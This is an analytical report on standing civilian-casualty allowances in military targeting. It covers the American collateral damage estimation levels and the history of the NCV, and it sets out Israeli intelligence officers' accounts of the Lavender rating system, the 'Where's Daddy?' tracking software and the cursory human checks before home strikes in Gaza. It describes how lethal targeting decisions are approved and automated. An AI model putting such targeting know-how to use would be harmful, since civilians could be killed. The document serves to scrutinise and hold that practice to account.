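# Standing civilian-casualty allowances and the approval of machine-generated strike lists

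## How a strike is approved and where a casualty allowance enters

A casualty allowance is a limit, set in advance, on how many civilians an officer may expect to kill in one strike without asking a superior. Israeli intelligence officers have said the army used such allowances in Gaza with software that marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputes central parts of their account. Israeli sources call the allowance a "collateral damage degree". The nearest American term is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike must go to a higher authority.

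The effect of a casualty allowance depends on where it enters the approval of a strike. The steps below are American, because much of the American process is public. NATO has approved the American method of estimating civilian harm for use in its own operations, and Australia has drawn on it. Israeli practice may not match every step.

### From nomination to attack

A planned strike begins with a target nomination, in which someone proposes a person or place for attack. NATO's definition of "target" includes any area, structure, object, person or group of people. The plainest outline of the steps that follow is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of 47 briefing slides from the legal office of America's most senior military officers. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained the slides through a freedom-of-information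 request about drones, and a lawyer, Manes (2010), submitted them to a federal court in *Declaration of Jonathan Manes*.

Intelligence agencies first vet the nomination. Their analysts check what the target is, where it is, what it does for the enemy and what intelligence the force would lose by destroying it, and then the agencies vote. Next, the staff validate the target by asking whether the attack would serve the commander's aims, and whether the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use weapons) allow it.

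The legal part of that check depends on who or what the target is, and Schmitt and Schauss (2019) set out the test in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*. A person is a lawful target if he belongs to the enemy's armed forces or to an organised armed group. Anyone else is a civilian, whom a force may attack only while he takes a direct part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross would treat members of an armed group as lawful targets only if their continuous function is combat. A house becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction brings a definite military advantage. Where there is doubt, the law presumes that the person or house is civilian. Schmitt and Schauss argue that this presumption cannot rule out every attack made with some doubt, since states have always made such attacks, but they decline to say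 how much doubt is too much.

American forces require positive identification, meaning "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. They must establish it during planning and again just before the attack, and without it the process stops. Writers with military experience explained in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, that if a drone crew loses sight of the man they are following, they must identify him again.

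Analysts then locate the target by drawing its outline on an image, recording its coordinates and marking it off from the civilian buildings around it. They add any error in the position to the weapon's own inaccuracy when they work out how far the danger extends.

Planners then choose a weapon and a way of delivering it, a step the US military calls weaponeering. These choices do much to protect civilians. A delayed fuze lets the bomb burst inside the building or underground, so that walls or soil absorb the fragments. A different direction of approach throws most of the blast and debris away from the neighbours. Planners can also move the aim point to the side of the target farthest from the neighbours.

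With a weapon in mind, an analyst makes the collateral damage estimate: a forecast, before the strike, of the civilians it will kill or injure and the civilian property it will damage. The American method has five levels. At the first four, the analyst measures the weapon's danger radius from the target and looks for civilian people or buildings inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. If there are some, the analyst tries again with tighter restrictions on the weapon, the fuze and the approach. Only at the fifth level, when no restriction has cleared the area, does anyone count heads. The slides have the count as a product of three things:

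casualty estimate = affected area × people per unit of area × casualty factor

The casualty factor is the fraction of people present whom the analyst expects to become casualties, and it is either 1.0 or 0.25. In an invented example, the population tables put six people in a house beside the target, with a factor of 1.0, and eight in a house slightly farther away, with a factor of 0.25. The estimate is then 6 + 2 = 8 casualties. The American estimate includes the injured, while a casualty allowance, as defined above, counts only deaths, so the two can't be compared without adjustment.

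The figure of eight is a rough estimate, and the lawyers who wrote the slides conceded that casualty estimation "is not an exact science". The tables give typical numbers for day and night, and analysts replace them with better ones only if someone has watched the building. The method leaves out people whose presence nobody could predict, such as passing pedestrians and drivers. It also leaves out bombs that malfunction, and a later instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) also excludes explosions that the strike sets off in stored fuel or ammunition. For urgent targets, a pilot or forward observer may make the estimate on the spot, usually by voice, which the same instruction classes as a degraded mode with more risk.

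The estimate then informs the judgement of proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to kill or injure civilians, damage civilian objects, or both, to a degree "which would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States never joined the Protocol, but according to Schmitt and Schauss it generally accepts the targeting rules they cite as customary law. Lawyers judge the attacker by what he knew or should have known beforehand, not by how many people turned out to be in the house. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the article in Just Security calls the result highly subjective. It argues that in practice civilians get more protection from the separate duty to take precautions, which includes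 verifying the target, looking for a less harmful weapon or method and, where possible, giving a warning.

Approval is the last step before a strike. Staff brief a commander, who approves or refuses, and they pass the decision to the units involved. If the commander approves, the aircraft attacks and analysts then assess the damage. A casualty allowance enters at the approval step, because under the American rules of engagement the casualty estimate and the type of target determine which commander can approve the strike.

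### One number, two jobs

An allowance can work as an escalation trigger, sending any strike with a casualty estimate above it to a superior for approval. In an example from Just Security, a strike is estimated to kill two civilians, and this harm is not excessive for the advantage expected, but the rules may still require a one-star general to approve the attack instead of the lower-ranking team that handles targets. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, formerly an adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended cut-off values in Defense Daily, arguing that without them commanders lack a "forcing mechanism" that makes them discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

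The same number can also work as a standing permission, which lets an officer approve strikes below it without weighing each one. An order to refer every strike with more than five expected deaths leaves the officer to decide the rest. He may weigh each of these as carefully as the general would have, or he may treat the number as the answer and accept a strike with four expected deaths because four is less than five.

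In American doctrine, a 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists five questions that someone must answer before any attack. The fifth combines, in a single sentence, whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage and whether the decision must go to the next level of command. An officer can compare two numbers to decide whether to refer the decision upward, but cannot determine that way whether the harm is excessive.

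Delegation alone does not remove the duty to weigh. Article 57 of the Protocol places that duty on those who plan or decide upon an attack, whatever their rank, so a captain who decides takes on the duty his general would otherwise have had. The Joint Chiefs wrote that nothing in their method "limits or increases" anyone's obligations under the law of war. The French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presented collateral damage estimation as a decision aid rather than a restrictive framework. In principle, then, a strike below the number needs the same judgement as a strike above it. Evidence is needed to establish whether officers still make that judgement below the number. Lawyers dispute whether a fixed number can satisfy the proportionality rule at all.

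### Eight expected deaths under three allowances

Suppose an officer in a targeting team has a proposal to bomb a house at night. The target is an enemy brigade commander who is directing an offensive, and the estimate is eight civilian deaths.

With an allowance of 0, the officer cannot approve the strike himself and must send it to a superior, such as a general. The general may well approve it, but first has to judge what the man's death would be worth. That includes considering whether the offensive would falter without him or he has a capable deputy, whether the force could catch him on the road the next day, and whether a smaller bomb would be enough.

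With an allowance of 5, the strike also goes to the general because the estimate is eight, but the officer has a practical reason to rework the plan first. If a smaller weapon lowers the estimate to four, he can decide alone. With an allowance of 0, even the reworked strike would go to the general.

With an allowance of 20, the officer decides at once. The only test the allowance adds is whether the estimate of eight civilian deaths exceeds 20. He must still make the same legal judgement as the general and the same effort to reduce the expected deaths, but he doesn't have to explain his decision to anyone.

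If the target in the same house is instead a low-ranking fighter who guards a depot, the estimate is still eight civilian deaths. Under allowances of 0 and 5, a general has to weigh those deaths against the loss of one guard whom the enemy can replace within the week, and it is hard to see how he could justify the strike. Under an allowance of 20, the strike passes the same test as the strike on the brigade commander. The allowance limits harm without regard to advantage, whereas proportionality requires comparing the two.

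A force can meet part of this objection by setting separate allowances by rank, perhaps 20 for a brigade commander and 0 for a guard. The best argument for a standing permission is that senior officers have then done some of the weighing beforehand for a whole class of targets. They may have had time, legal advice and a view of the whole campaign, which a tired captain lacks at three in the morning. But they were judging a typical brigade commander and could not know that a particular one had lost his post the week before, or that the family next door would leave at dawn, so someone still has to examine each case.

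The estimate of eight also leaves out the target himself, which matters more when a machine has supplied the name. If the analysts have the wrong man and he is a civilian, the strike can be expected to kill nine civilians for no military advantage, yet the estimate on the form is still eight, below the allowance of twenty. According to a footnote by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. With an allowance of 0 or 5, the file would at least have gone to a second person, who might have noticed the error.

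### Why a long list makes case-by-case approval costly

Each step above takes someone's time. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, analysts must build an electronic folder of properly cited evidence that a building is, for example, a weapons cache and not a general store, and the target must then pass vetting by the intelligence agencies. The manual is 230 pages long, as Aftergood (2016) noted in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*.

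The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier edition of the 2015 instruction, also describes estimates as "perishable". Imagery may be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggests that the area has changed. A strike that waits for a general's approval may therefore need a new estimate by the time he reviews it. If a staff nominates a hundred strikes a day and the general can review ten, the other ninety wait, and some of those will have to be estimated again.

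Armies have long had more targets than they could hit. In the U.S. Army's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for The Targeting Process*, an older field manual, planners rank the targets and draw a "cut line", below which they expect to strike nothing because there are too few aircraft or other weapons. When weapons are plentiful, the shortage is instead of people to check and approve the targets. A Just Security article defending the American record acknowledges that many of these procedures developed during counter-insurgency and would be unworkable at the scale and pace of a war against a comparable power. It adds that civilians are in most danger when there is little time to deliberate.

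A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the formal decision to a person. If it rates people, its operators choose a score threshold, the rating above which it marks someone as a suspected militant. Lowering the threshold lengthens the list. A longer list reduces review time, the time a person spends checking one nominated target before approving or rejecting it, unless the force adds staff or leaves names unexamined. Raising the casualty allowance means fewer strikes have to wait for a general's approval, but it doesn't give analysts more time to establish who is in a targeted house.

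## What American documents say about casualty cut-off values

For years the American military included a casualty allowance, the NCV, in its method for estimating civilian harm, but it removed the allowance in 2018. A 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff gives the fullest public account of how the NCV worked. Most of the known values come from reporters and former officers, because the military has usually kept them secret.

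### What each level adds to the estimate

Since analysts count people only at the fifth and last level, the first four decide which strikes the NCV can catch at all.

At level 1 the analyst draws a single danger radius, wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory, and checks inside it for homes, schools and other civilian objects. If there are none, the commander may use any of those weapons. The analyst also looks for human shields, chemicals that could drift, and signs that the target serves civilians as well as the enemy, as a power station might. A dual-use target goes to level 5 whatever surrounds it, and the analyst counts everyone inside as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise.

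Level 2 restricts the attack to guided weapons, which allows a smaller radius. Level 3 assesses one particular warhead and fuze. Level 4 considers how neighbouring buildings are constructed, and nearly always requires the bomb to burst inside the target or underground. Each added restriction also raises the risk that the attack will fail or that the crew will have to fly a more dangerous approach.

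A "low" result at these levels still leaves some risk. At the first three levels, the danger radius ends where a person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. If twenty people stood just outside it, the analyst would report a low estimate and count nobody, although on average almost two of them could be seriously wounded. The Joint Chiefs round the radii upward, so the real risk should be smaller. Level 4 uses damage to buildings instead of wounds, and the blast must do less than 1 per cent structural damage to neighbouring buildings. The reasoning is that civilians are mostly indoors, where collapsing walls and debris cause most deaths. The Joint Chiefs conceded that nobody had characterised the debris that blast throws out, though forces had seen it seriously harm civilians.

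At level 5 the hour of the attack can decide the result. Suppose a quarter of a 1,500-square-foot house lies inside the danger area, which makes 375 square feet. In this invented case the population table gives eight people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day, and the casualty factor is 1.0:

night: 0.375 × 8 × 1.0 = 3 casualties

day: 0.375 × 2 × 1.0 = 0.75, which rounds up to 1 casualty

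With an NCV of 0, both estimates are too high. With an NCV of 2, the analyst reports a low estimate and adds the restriction "Day attack only". With an NCV of 5, the estimate is low at any hour. At level 5, therefore, "low" means only that the estimate does not exceed the limit. With an NCV of 30, a strike that staff expect to cause 30 civilian casualties gets a low estimate. The Joint Chiefs warned, however, that commanders assume significant risk with any target that reaches level 5.

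### Who approves above the number

If the estimate exceeded the NCV at every available hour, the strike needed the approval of the defense secretary or the president, unless an order had delegated that power. Such an order could move the decision down several ranks without changing the NCV.

The defense secretary or the president normally set the casualty cut-off value (NCV) in the rules of engagement for a particular operation. If they gave no guidance, the four-star commander responsible for the region could set his own. There could also be several tiers. In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, a former senior military lawyer described a system in which the number of expected casualties determined the level of commander required. He called the NCV "a way of deciding who can approve the attack", not whether it could go ahead.

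Even with a low casualty estimate, a target could need national approval because of the political consequences, because the weapon's effects might cross a border, or because the attack might release something toxic.

The method for estimating casualties leaves out passers-by, weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions. The Joint Chiefs also required no estimate for tank guns, machine guns, or aircraft guns and rockets up to 105 mm, so the cut-off value did not apply to them, although the law of war still did. They told commanders not to treat the method as the sole reason for delaying fire on a lawful target, and they did not limit the right of self-defence. Margulies argues in the law journal article *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that certain American targeting units relied too heavily on claims of self-defence, which let them avoid rules that senior commanders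 had imposed to limit civilian harm.

An airstrike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how much a casualty estimate can miss. American forces dropped a guided bomb of about 500 pounds, with a delayed fuze, on two snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the Pentagon's account in Defense Daily, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. The information sent to Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, conflicted on whether the risk to civilians was high. If the staff expected no casualties, even an NCV of 0 would not have required approval from anyone more senior.

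### Where the numbers came from

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, traced the numerical limit to a failed attempt to kill the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, on 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan. At the time, Gersten ran the cell that operated Predator drones for the air commander, Charles Wald. Gersten told Defense Daily that a drone had found Omar leaving his house in Kandahar and that Wald wanted to strike. A Central Command lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away.

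Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten said the main purpose was to answer lawyers and others who second-guessed commanders. If the limit had been six and four bystanders were in view, Wald could have ended the argument by citing the limit. By Gersten's account, the limit began as a standing permission, and its use for referring decisions to higher command was secondary. This is one officer's recollection, and he plainly thinks the lawyers had too much say. But he was in the room for the failed strike, and he was not trying to make the number look good, since he goes on to call it a fallacy.

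Defense Daily gives a limit of 30 civilian casualties for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. BuzzFeed News gives the same number for the period just after the invasion and attributes it to documents that WikiLeaks released. The figure is therefore fairly secure, though the two outlets may be drawing on the same material. It is less certain who approved strikes above 30. Some accounts say the defense secretary did, but neither outlet names an approver. The claim is plausible because the 2015 instruction would have sent such strikes to him by default, but that doesn't establish what the rule was twelve years earlier.

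The numbers for the following years are harder to reconcile. A recently retired officer told Military Times that the value had been as high as 26 for some targets in Iraq during the troop surge that began in 2007, and nine in Afghanistan during the surge of 2010. BuzzFeed News puts the Afghan figure as low as one. Both could be right, since different forces and even individual operations could have different NCVs at the same time. The sources may also be using the term differently. Military Times sometimes describes the value as a forecast of how many deaths an attack would probably cause, whereas the Joint Chiefs defined the NCV as a limit on the forecast. Several officials who spoke to reporters also talked about deaths, not casualties.

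### The war on Islamic State

The United States began bombing Islamic State in August 2014 under a very strict limit on civilian casualties. In March 2015 an airstrike on an Islamic State checkpoint at Hatra, in northern Iraq, probably killed four civilians, one of them a child. Central Command's first statements about the strike were wrong. In November the Pentagon declassified a 60-page investigation. According to BuzzFeed News, it found that the strike had violated the standard in force, "NCV = 0", meaning a non-combatant casualty cut-off value of zero.

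Four deaths do not by themselves violate that standard, because the limit applies to what commanders expect before a strike. BuzzFeed News does not explain what the people who planned or flew the Hatra strike expected, or which rank could have approved it with civilians present. The investigation is good evidence that a written limit of zero existed in March 2015, but weaker evidence of how anyone applied it.

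A limit of zero hampered the campaign. Soon after the bombing reached Syria in September 2014, commanders located seven buildings that Islamic State used as headquarters in Raqqa. The retired officer told Military Times that the commanders left the buildings standing because civilians were too close.

The Pentagon loosened its practice in late 2015, a change that six anonymous defense officials described to Military Times in April 2016. Authority to approve strikes that might kill civilians had moved from Central Command to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the war. The number of acceptable casualties now depended on the target's value and location, and in several areas it went up to 10. These areas could be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only a few hours. The riskiest strikes still needed White House approval.

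Gersten, by then MacFarland's deputy for operations and intelligence, has said on the record that he asked MacFarland for approval when a strike exceeded the limit, such as when he thought he needed an NCV of 14 or 15. MacFarland eventually told him to call Central Command instead. Gersten then called its commander, Lloyd Austin, sometimes waking him at night. By Gersten's account, Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best. This fits the anonymous officials' version if MacFarland could only approve an NCV of up to about 10, but neither outlet confirms that limit.

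If the recollection is even roughly accurate, going to a superior did not stop any of Gersten's strikes. Austin's approval may have been a formality, or Gersten may have asked only when he had a strong case, because he knew he would have to wake a four-star general to make it. In the second case, the need to ask would have discouraged weaker requests. We can't tell which explanation is right from his account, because it includes nothing about the strikes he decided not to ask for. He did say that discussions could take hours when there was time for them.

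The sources differ on when the limit of zero ended. Defense Daily reports that it applied to most targets until the end of 2016, a year after Military Times dates the change. Most likely, zero remained the default while commanders made more and more exceptions. Gersten said that "we ran zero for the longest time", and that the limit rose with the importance of the target, from typically zero for a low-level commander to 30 for Osama bin Laden.

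| Place and date | Reported number | Who could approve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Not stated | Defense Daily, BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq, surge from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Not stated | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, surge of 2010 | 9, or as low as 1 | Not stated | Military Times, BuzzFeed News |
| Hatra, Iraq, March 2015 | 0 | Above 0, a more senior commander; rank not stated | BuzzFeed News |
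| Iraq and Syria, late 2015 to April 2016 | Up to 10 in some areas | MacFarland; the White House for the riskiest strikes | Military Times |
| Iraq and Syria, 2015–16 | Requests for 14 or 15 | Austin, at Central Command | Defense Daily |

### Strikes below the number

The instruction and the officials' accounts show fairly clearly who had authority over which strikes, but they give much less evidence of how carefully an officer weighed a strike he could approve alone.

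The most direct evidence is a remark that BuzzFeed News reported second-hand. According to an unnamed source who was present, an American intelligence official asked a team in the special operations drone programme how they decided when there were too many civilians to risk a strike. A soldier answered that "as long as it's under 10", they could shoot. Taken at face value, the soldier was treating the limit as the whole answer, which is the danger of a standing permission. But this is one sentence from a conversation, and he may have left out the rest of the procedure because everyone in the room knew it.

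Six other officials told Military Times that commanders took considerable care. They attacked at night when buildings were emptier, chose bombs that threw fewer fragments, steered laser-guided bombs away if civilians came too close, and dropped leaflets to warn drivers before bombing oil tankers. Those measures reduce the expected harm, but an officer can take all of them and still never ask whether the target is worth the four civilians who remain in the estimate. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that no table sets out how many civilian casualties a tank or a command post is worth. The officer was responsible for that judgement when the estimate was below the NCV.

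Speed is another reason for doubt. A senior official told Military Times that the vast majority of strikes in Iraq and Syria were "dynamic", meaning that crews attacked targets as they appeared. For such targets, the Joint Chiefs allowed on-the-spot estimates, which typically left out the level 4 analysis of nearby buildings. It is unclear how many strikes relied on these estimates, but a limit of 10 means less when expected casualties are guessed quickly over the radio.

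The 2015 instruction required analysts to put the assumptions behind an estimate into an electronic target folder. The folder could show how the staff arrived at four expected casualties, but not why the commander thought the target justified them. Investigations examine reasons more fully, but they begin only after a strike has gone wrong or someone has alleged that it did. In *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment that Congress ordered, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) found that the detail in these investigations varied widely. Even the people involved in an incident often never saw the findings. An officer who approved strikes below the limit could therefore go a long time without learning whether his judgement had been sound.

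### The removal in 2018

The Pentagon dropped the NCV from its doctrine in 2018, and few people outside the military noticed. It called the change one of its lessons from the war on Islamic State. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that the military had not found the values "to be either effective or useful". He also said it was generally impractical to produce statistics on whether a particular estimation tool reduced civilian casualties. He was talking about software, but the same difficulty applies to a cut-off value, and Defense Daily reports no data to support his statement about the NCV.

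Gersten objected that a number fixed in advance cannot allow for the confusion of combat or for decisions that commanders must make in seconds. He thought they should rely on their training in the law of war. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected specifically to a limit of zero. He argued that it went far beyond what the law demands and, by lengthening the war, gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. A former official told BuzzFeed News that once fighters know the Americans will not strike with civilians present, they will keep civilians beside them. The last two arguments are serious objections to a strict and well-publicised limit, but weaker objections to having any number, since the Pentagon could have raised the limit or kept it secret.

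Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in 2003 and later advised the Dutch civilian-protection organisation PAX, doubted the casualty estimates. He recalled that planners in 2003 used old census figures for Iraq. American investigators stopped visiting strike sites in 2015, so nobody was checking the expected deaths against the actual ones. He thought a limit on an untested forecast served little purpose. McNerney and colleagues support part of this. They found that the military had inherent difficulty detecting civilian harm from the air, and they cited a Joint Staff review in which outside reports accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. The lack of testing seems to me the most damaging criticism of the NCV, but it applies equally to the estimates, which the Pentagon kept.

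Chris Woods, who directed Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, wanted to keep the limit. Like Sarah Holewinski, who valued it because it forced a discussion, he thought people who bomb from a distance need something that makes them consider the civilians below. He told Defense Daily that there was strong evidence that lower NCVs meant better outcomes for civilians. The article gives no figures, and the comparison is difficult because commanders tend to set low limits in wars where they already have reasons to be careful. Woods added that he might worry less about the limit's removal if the military had calibrated its estimates and learned from its mistakes, but he saw no sign of either.

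Garlasco said that a broader programme, civilian harm mitigation, had replaced the NCV. It covers training, teams that track casualties, investigations, payments to victims and applying lessons in later training. The Pentagon published an action plan along these lines in August 2022. Such a programme may well protect more civilians than a cut-off value did, but Garlasco mentioned no rule requiring higher-level approval for a strike expected to cause too many casualties.

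It is unclear whether a numerical limit had returned by 2026, or whether one applied in that year's Iran war. Although the limit was removed from the estimation method, a defense secretary or regional commander might still be able to write one into the rules of engagement for a single operation. The numbers had always been in those rules, and the rules are seldom public.

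## What Israeli officers said about approving strikes in Gaza

The fullest public account of how Israel used casualty allowances in Gaza comes from officers who worked under them. In April 2024, the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Jerusalem-based journalist Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, and +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). All six had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and had themselves used AI to generate targets for assassination.

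Not all of them had necessarily done every step. The article identifies some speakers by letter, A. to E., and others only as "one source", so the same person may appear under both descriptions. When it attributes a claim to "the sources", readers can't tell how many of the six made it.

Abraham told Democracy Now!, an American news programme, that the people he spoke to were "shocked by committing atrocities". Officers who take such a story to a critical journalist are probably more troubled than their colleagues. But some also described decisions of their own that reflect badly on them, and B., a senior officer, partly defended the software, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from RUSI, a British defence institute, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless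 the army opens its systems.

### Every fighter a target

The officers said that in Israel's earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army's legal rules allowed it to kill in his home, even with civilians around. For each target, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas, find out where he lived and how to reach him, and establish when he was at home. The army called this process "incrimination". It was slow, but the list held only a few dozen names.

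According to +972 and Local Call's sources as a group, the army decided after 7 October to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. B. added that Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war and didn't know who they were. The decision therefore made targets of tens of thousands of men, most of whom the army could not yet name.

One officer was surprised that his superiors wanted to bomb a house to kill a foot soldier who mattered so little to the fighting. He called such men "garbage targets", though he thought bombing them was more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises for deterrence.

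The army was interested in automating this work before the war. In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, published a book under the initials Y.S., and five sources in the unit confirmed to +972 and Local Call that he was the author. He complained that people were a bottleneck because they cannot produce enough targets per day in wartime, however many an army assigns to the task. He proposed a "target machine" that could produce tens of thousands of targets, with people deciding whether to attack.

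### How Lavender rated people

Lavender is a decision-support system that, according to the officers, draws on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Engineers first feed it data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software picks out features that these people share, then looks for those features in everyone else. Examples in the book by the commander of Unit 8200 include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often.

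An officer who spoke in public supported this part of the account. +972 and Local Call obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who commanded Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said his unit chose the threshold for attack. He said the army first used it in May 2021, to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. He also stressed that people made the decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the army had such a system before the war, but it can't show how officers used it afterwards.

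Another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marks buildings as targets. It became widely known through +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 article that drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the Gospel could generate targets almost automatically, far faster than people had. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the Israeli military told reporters that the Gospel helped find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. The seven sources said it also made it easier to strike homes where a single junior member of Hamas lived, so both systems could lead to strikes on the same house.

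Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. The military denied that a kill list existed. B. described 37,000 as a peak, because the total depended on the score threshold. He said that on days when too few people scored high enough, his colleagues attacked at a lower threshold, under pressure from superiors for more targets. At times the army also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then flagged police officers and civil defence workers.

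The data science team that trained Lavender also used the broad definition. Only one of the six sources reported this, but he had worked with the team. He said its examples of operatives included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the software learns from the phone habits of rescue workers, it will give high ratings to other people with similar habits.

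Software marked the 37,000 people, and the article gives no total for how many of them officers approved or the air force struck. B. spoke of "thousands of people" killed. In late November 2023, +972 and Local Call reported the army's estimate that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 armed militants. Even the top of that range is fewer than one militant killed for every twelve names on the list at its peak.

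The number of targets struck is no substitute, because it covers targets of every kind. OPB reported more than 22,000 by mid-December. Of the 2,687 targets that the army said it had bombed in the first five days, 1,329 were "power targets", the army's term for high-rises and public buildings.

### The sample of several hundred names

Lavender was at first only an aid. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and found that it had been right about 90 per cent of them. The army then authorised officers to adopt its lists wholesale. If Lavender marked a man as a militant, they were to treat that much like an order, and did not have to ask why it had marked him or look at the raw intelligence. The article attributes this to several sources, and B. separately confirmed the 90 per cent figure. It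 doesn't say whether any of the six sources had checked the sample themselves.

A random sample of that size is large enough for a rough estimate. If it held 400 names and 360 were right, the usual margin of error would put the accuracy of the whole list between about 87 and 93 per cent. The more serious problem is that +972 and Local Call give "right" two meanings. In one passage they write that the staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the wrong 10 per cent did not belong to its military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so a policeman could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. One source complained that the boundary was vague, and asked whether someone who had left Hamas, or who helped it without a salary, should count.

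The result also applied only to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample. In a hypothetical case, a list of 10,000 names is 90 per cent right, and a lower threshold adds another 10,000 that are 70 per cent right. The combined list would be 80 per cent right, though officers might still quote 90. If 90 per cent had held for all 37,000 people marked at the peak, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700. The true number was probably higher if the army reached that peak by lowering the threshold.

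The officers said the army knowingly accepted the errors. One said that mistakes "were treated statistically", so an officer who was unsure about one man could rely on the accuracy of the whole list. Another thought this reasonable for junior suspects, because in war there was no time to incriminate every target and only a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time. But an officer could not tell from an average accuracy of 90 per cent whether a particular man was among the 10 per cent wrongly identified.

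### The check that the target was a man

The sources said that before bombing a junior suspect's house, staff had to check only that the person Lavender had marked was male. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake. B. made this check dozens of times a day and said it took him seconds. He could do it by listening to the person's voice. He said officers had checked more at first but stopped the extra checks once they thought the software was usually right. The military says an analyst independently examines every target.

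The check could catch a mistake only if the person wrongly marked was a woman, and most of the mistakes the officers described mainly affected men. Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, or a man who happened to share an operative's name and nickname. It also marked people who used a phone that had once belonged to an operative, which B. said caused most of its mistakes. If a fighter gave his phone to his wife, a listener would hear a woman and reject the target, but if he gave it to his son or older brother, the listener would hear a man and accept it.

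In a hypothetical list of 100 names with ten mistakes, two of them women, the check would remove the two women and leave eight mistakes among 98 names, so the error rate would fall only from 10 to about 8 per cent. The check also did not screen out minors. One source said Lavender had marked some minors because operatives were usually over 17, but this was not a condition for being marked.

### From a name to a family home

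The army still had to find each man, and it looked for him at home. A. said that officers bombed operatives in their houses "without hesitation, as a first option", because a home was easier to hit than a man on the move. Surveillance could link everyone in Gaza to a house. Several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

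The sources said that in the first two weeks officers entered several thousand people into the tracking list. They were members of Hamas's Nukhba elite force and anti-tank units, and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said that some weeks later the list included everyone Lavender had marked. A later article in +972 Magazine describes Lavender's output as feeding into the tracker, but people evidently copied some of it over manually, since one source spoke of copying and pasting names from the lists.

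Another officer told +972 and Local Call that the number of attacks had fallen, so one day he added about 1,200 new targets to the tracking system without asking anyone. It made sense to him at the time, but in retrospect, he said, "it seems like a serious decision I made". He also said such decisions were not made at high levels. He is the only source for this episode, but he was describing his own act and had no obvious reason to invent it. Adding a name didn't authorise a strike, because the casualty allowance still applied to the house. The article doesn't say how many of the 1,200 the army later bombed.

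United Nations figures fit the claim that the army often struck homes with families inside. By 11 November 2023, at least 312 families in Gaza had lost ten or more members, compared with 20 families in the whole 2014 war. The figures don't include how many of those homes had a man on Lavender's list inside.

### The bomb

Three of the officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior suspects at home, to save the guided ones. C., who worked with several of the automated programs, said these bombs usually destroyed the whole house on top of the people in it. According to one source, the army did not attack junior suspects who lived in high-rises, because killing them there would take an expensive bomb that could destroy a single floor.

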